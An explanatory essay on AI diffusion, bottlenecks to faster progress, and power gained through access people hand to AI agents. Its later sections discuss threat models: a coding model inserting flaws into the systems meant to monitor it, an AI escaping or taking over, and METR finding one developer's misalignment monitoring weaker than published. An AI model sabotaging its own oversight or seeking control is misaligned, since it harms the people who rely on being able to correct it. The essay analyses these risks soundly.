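Amodei expects the limits to matter most at first, and less as intelligence makes it possible to get around them. He estimates that in biology about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, partly because many past ones came later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that ideas were sometimes the scarce factor, but not of how many other discoveries could already be made.

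Unlike the others, the fourth factor, constraints from humans, limits only an AI that respects it, as Amodei acknowledges. For example, a law against unapproved medical trials slows an honest laboratory much more than a criminal one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and institutions to hold AI back for much longer. Their 2025 essay compares AI to electricity, which had enormous effects, but only over decades. They complain that the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" have "clouded our ability to reason clearly" and propose discussing capability and power separately (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

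They describe four stages between a laboratory result and a change in society: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, until the company began switching users to them automatically. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

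Narayanan's slides show how widespread use can have little effect. In an early estimate, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25 percent more productive, overall labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

The two accounts overlap a good deal, because Amodei's list also includes slow institutions. They differ over whether a better AI could remove the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor say many limits lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, intelligence could produce the trust that Patel considers the source of power, and much of the argument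 that change will be slow would fail.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. The project's staff also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast change. One of them, Scott Alexander, argues that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as a mind can be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they always meant experts with computers and good data, not unaided brains. They think such experts already come close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

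### Faster thinking in a slow project

Simple arithmetic shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose thinking takes up 30 percent of a project's time and the rest goes on experiments, deliveries, meetings and permits. If the thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take 70 percent of its original time, so it would run about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

More generally, if thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

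| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Instantaneous thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

For the project in the first row, an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would be hardly more useful than one that thought ten times as fast. In mathematics, where thinking takes up nearly all the time, it would be far more useful.

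Better thinking can get around this limit by making some of the other work unnecessary, as with the drug that needed only a third of its experiments. Cheap thinking can also get around it by letting a company start more projects at once. Each project would still take at least 70 percent as long as before, but a company running ten projects instead of one would get far more done if it had a laboratory for each.

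### Writing software and releasing it

Programming is a good test because AI is very good at it and it needs no laboratory. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

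Public software releases have increased much less than the code developers write with AI. Developers started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. The newest tools alone produced 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more releases (Quartz, 2026). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not.

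The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that software production is only as strong as its weakest link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. We can see how much this matters by putting it into a standard economic formula. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight, output is

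(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Output starts at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8, an increase of 180 percent, raises output by 24 percent. Raising *A* to infinity raises it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but any similar weights give the same kind of result, which is that more AI soon stops helping unless people also do more.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found one of these weak links. They analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. AI agents made coding more productive, but the code then had to wait for review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

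These studies measure the early effects of tools that are still changing. If AI could also review the code reliably, something else would become the bottleneck. The limit on total usage may be harder to overcome, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. A thousand new apps can't all find users, however well AI writes and checks them. But counting releases or users misses some benefits, such as making an existing program faster or fixing its security holes.

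Even impressive examples can hide a lot of human work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't said how many attempts it took to write. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

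### AI research on AI

The companies that build AI are the most likely to escape these bottlenecks, because they know the tools best and do much of their research on computers. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own staff, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs, but 25 percent when they wrote the code that delivers models to users.

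A 46 percent success rate is very useful to a researcher who can check the results and redo the failures, but much less useful if nobody is checking. If failures were independent, a project that needed five such tasks in a row to succeed would finish without help about 2 percent of the time (0.46⁵). Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate would fall if they chose harder ones, even if the agents were improving.

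AI that can do more tasks doesn't necessarily make AI itself improve faster, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In November, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

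In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said in an interview that The News International published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

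The reports may all be accurate. METR looked at well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure and probably easiest to speed up. Google used its own index, and the two companies may use AI differently. Google's 88 percent also fits the arithmetic above, since a person who has to steer nearly every change limits how fast changes can come. But METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, at least inside an AI laboratory. There, the same people often invent the tool, build the product and adapt their work to it, so the four stages in that argument can pass quickly.

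### Access that people hand over

AI would have much less power if it had to take everything by outthinking us. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a chess game in which an average player with a full set of pieces could beat a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, a great human player with a 30-second head start would probably win consistently, even against an AI that thought a hundred times as fast. A lone AI that tried to conquer the world would start with far less than its opponents, and on this view no amount of intelligence could make up the difference.

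This works well against the idea of a mind that escapes from a box with nothing and defeats everyone. But the result depends on the starting position, which people can change. One reader of the essay thought it more likely that humanity "simply hands over the keys". We could turn over decisions to AI because it makes them better or more cheaply than we do, until we could no longer manage without it. The AI would have needed intelligence only to be, or seem, worth trusting with those decisions. Its power would be something like a general's, granted by other people and dependent on their continued obedience.

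People have already begun to do this in small ways. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that these agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

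A single agent with someone's email and credit card is about as powerful as a personal assistant. Ten million of them running on the same model are different because their decisions aren't independent. If each takes ten actions a day, and a flaw in the model makes one action in 100,000 harmful, they will take 1,000 harmful actions a day. If the flaw affects only how the agents respond to a particular event, such as a bank failure, they may all make the same mistake within the same hour. The agents could cause this harm without wanting power or being especially clever.

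People inside the AI companies have handed over much more. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. A model that writes most of a company's code could in principle insert flaws into it, including into the systems meant to monitor the model. Claude led a smaller share of the company's AI research and development, 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February, by Anthropic's estimate, which relies on ratings by its own models. People still supervised this work, but supervision is less effective if they have no time to read what they approve, and Chen and Stratton found reviewers elsewhere already struggling to keep up.

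In theory, users can take back the access they give an agent. A person can disconnect one from a bank account in a minute, but a company that has dismissed the programmers who understood its old system can't reverse its decision so easily. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud described where this might lead. He feared that humans would become a "useless head of state" of a machine economy they didn't understand. He expected life to look good for the average person for some time, as goods and services became cheaper, and he admitted that humans might keep collecting a small income from the economy forever. But he worried that they would be very vulnerable if the systems running the economy no longer had a reason to look after them. In the earlier example, the strong island's ruler had no reason to keep the peace once he had nothing to gain from trade. Humans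 could lose their protection in the same way, even without an invasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this. They argue that companies and governments can keep control of AI without a scientific breakthrough, even if its goals aren't what we would want. They want most of the effort to go into how people deploy AI, because AI gets its power when it is deployed. They are right that deployment offers many chances to limit what an AI can access. But the competition that makes firms adopt useful tools also rewards firms that give their agents more access and check them less.

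Slow adoption also doesn't protect us from attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI before using it to cause harm. A hospital may need years to approve an AI tool, but a criminal can use one against the hospital the day it's released. For such cases, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society so that attacks do less damage. The criminal still needs whatever the AI can't provide, as Aum Shinrikyo did. That is a real obstacle to making a weapon, but a much smaller one to breaking into a computer.

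In a review for Anthropic in October 2026, METR assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those with goals their developers didn't intend, was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the models are improving as fast as METR estimated two weeks later, their limited abilities may not keep the risk low for long.
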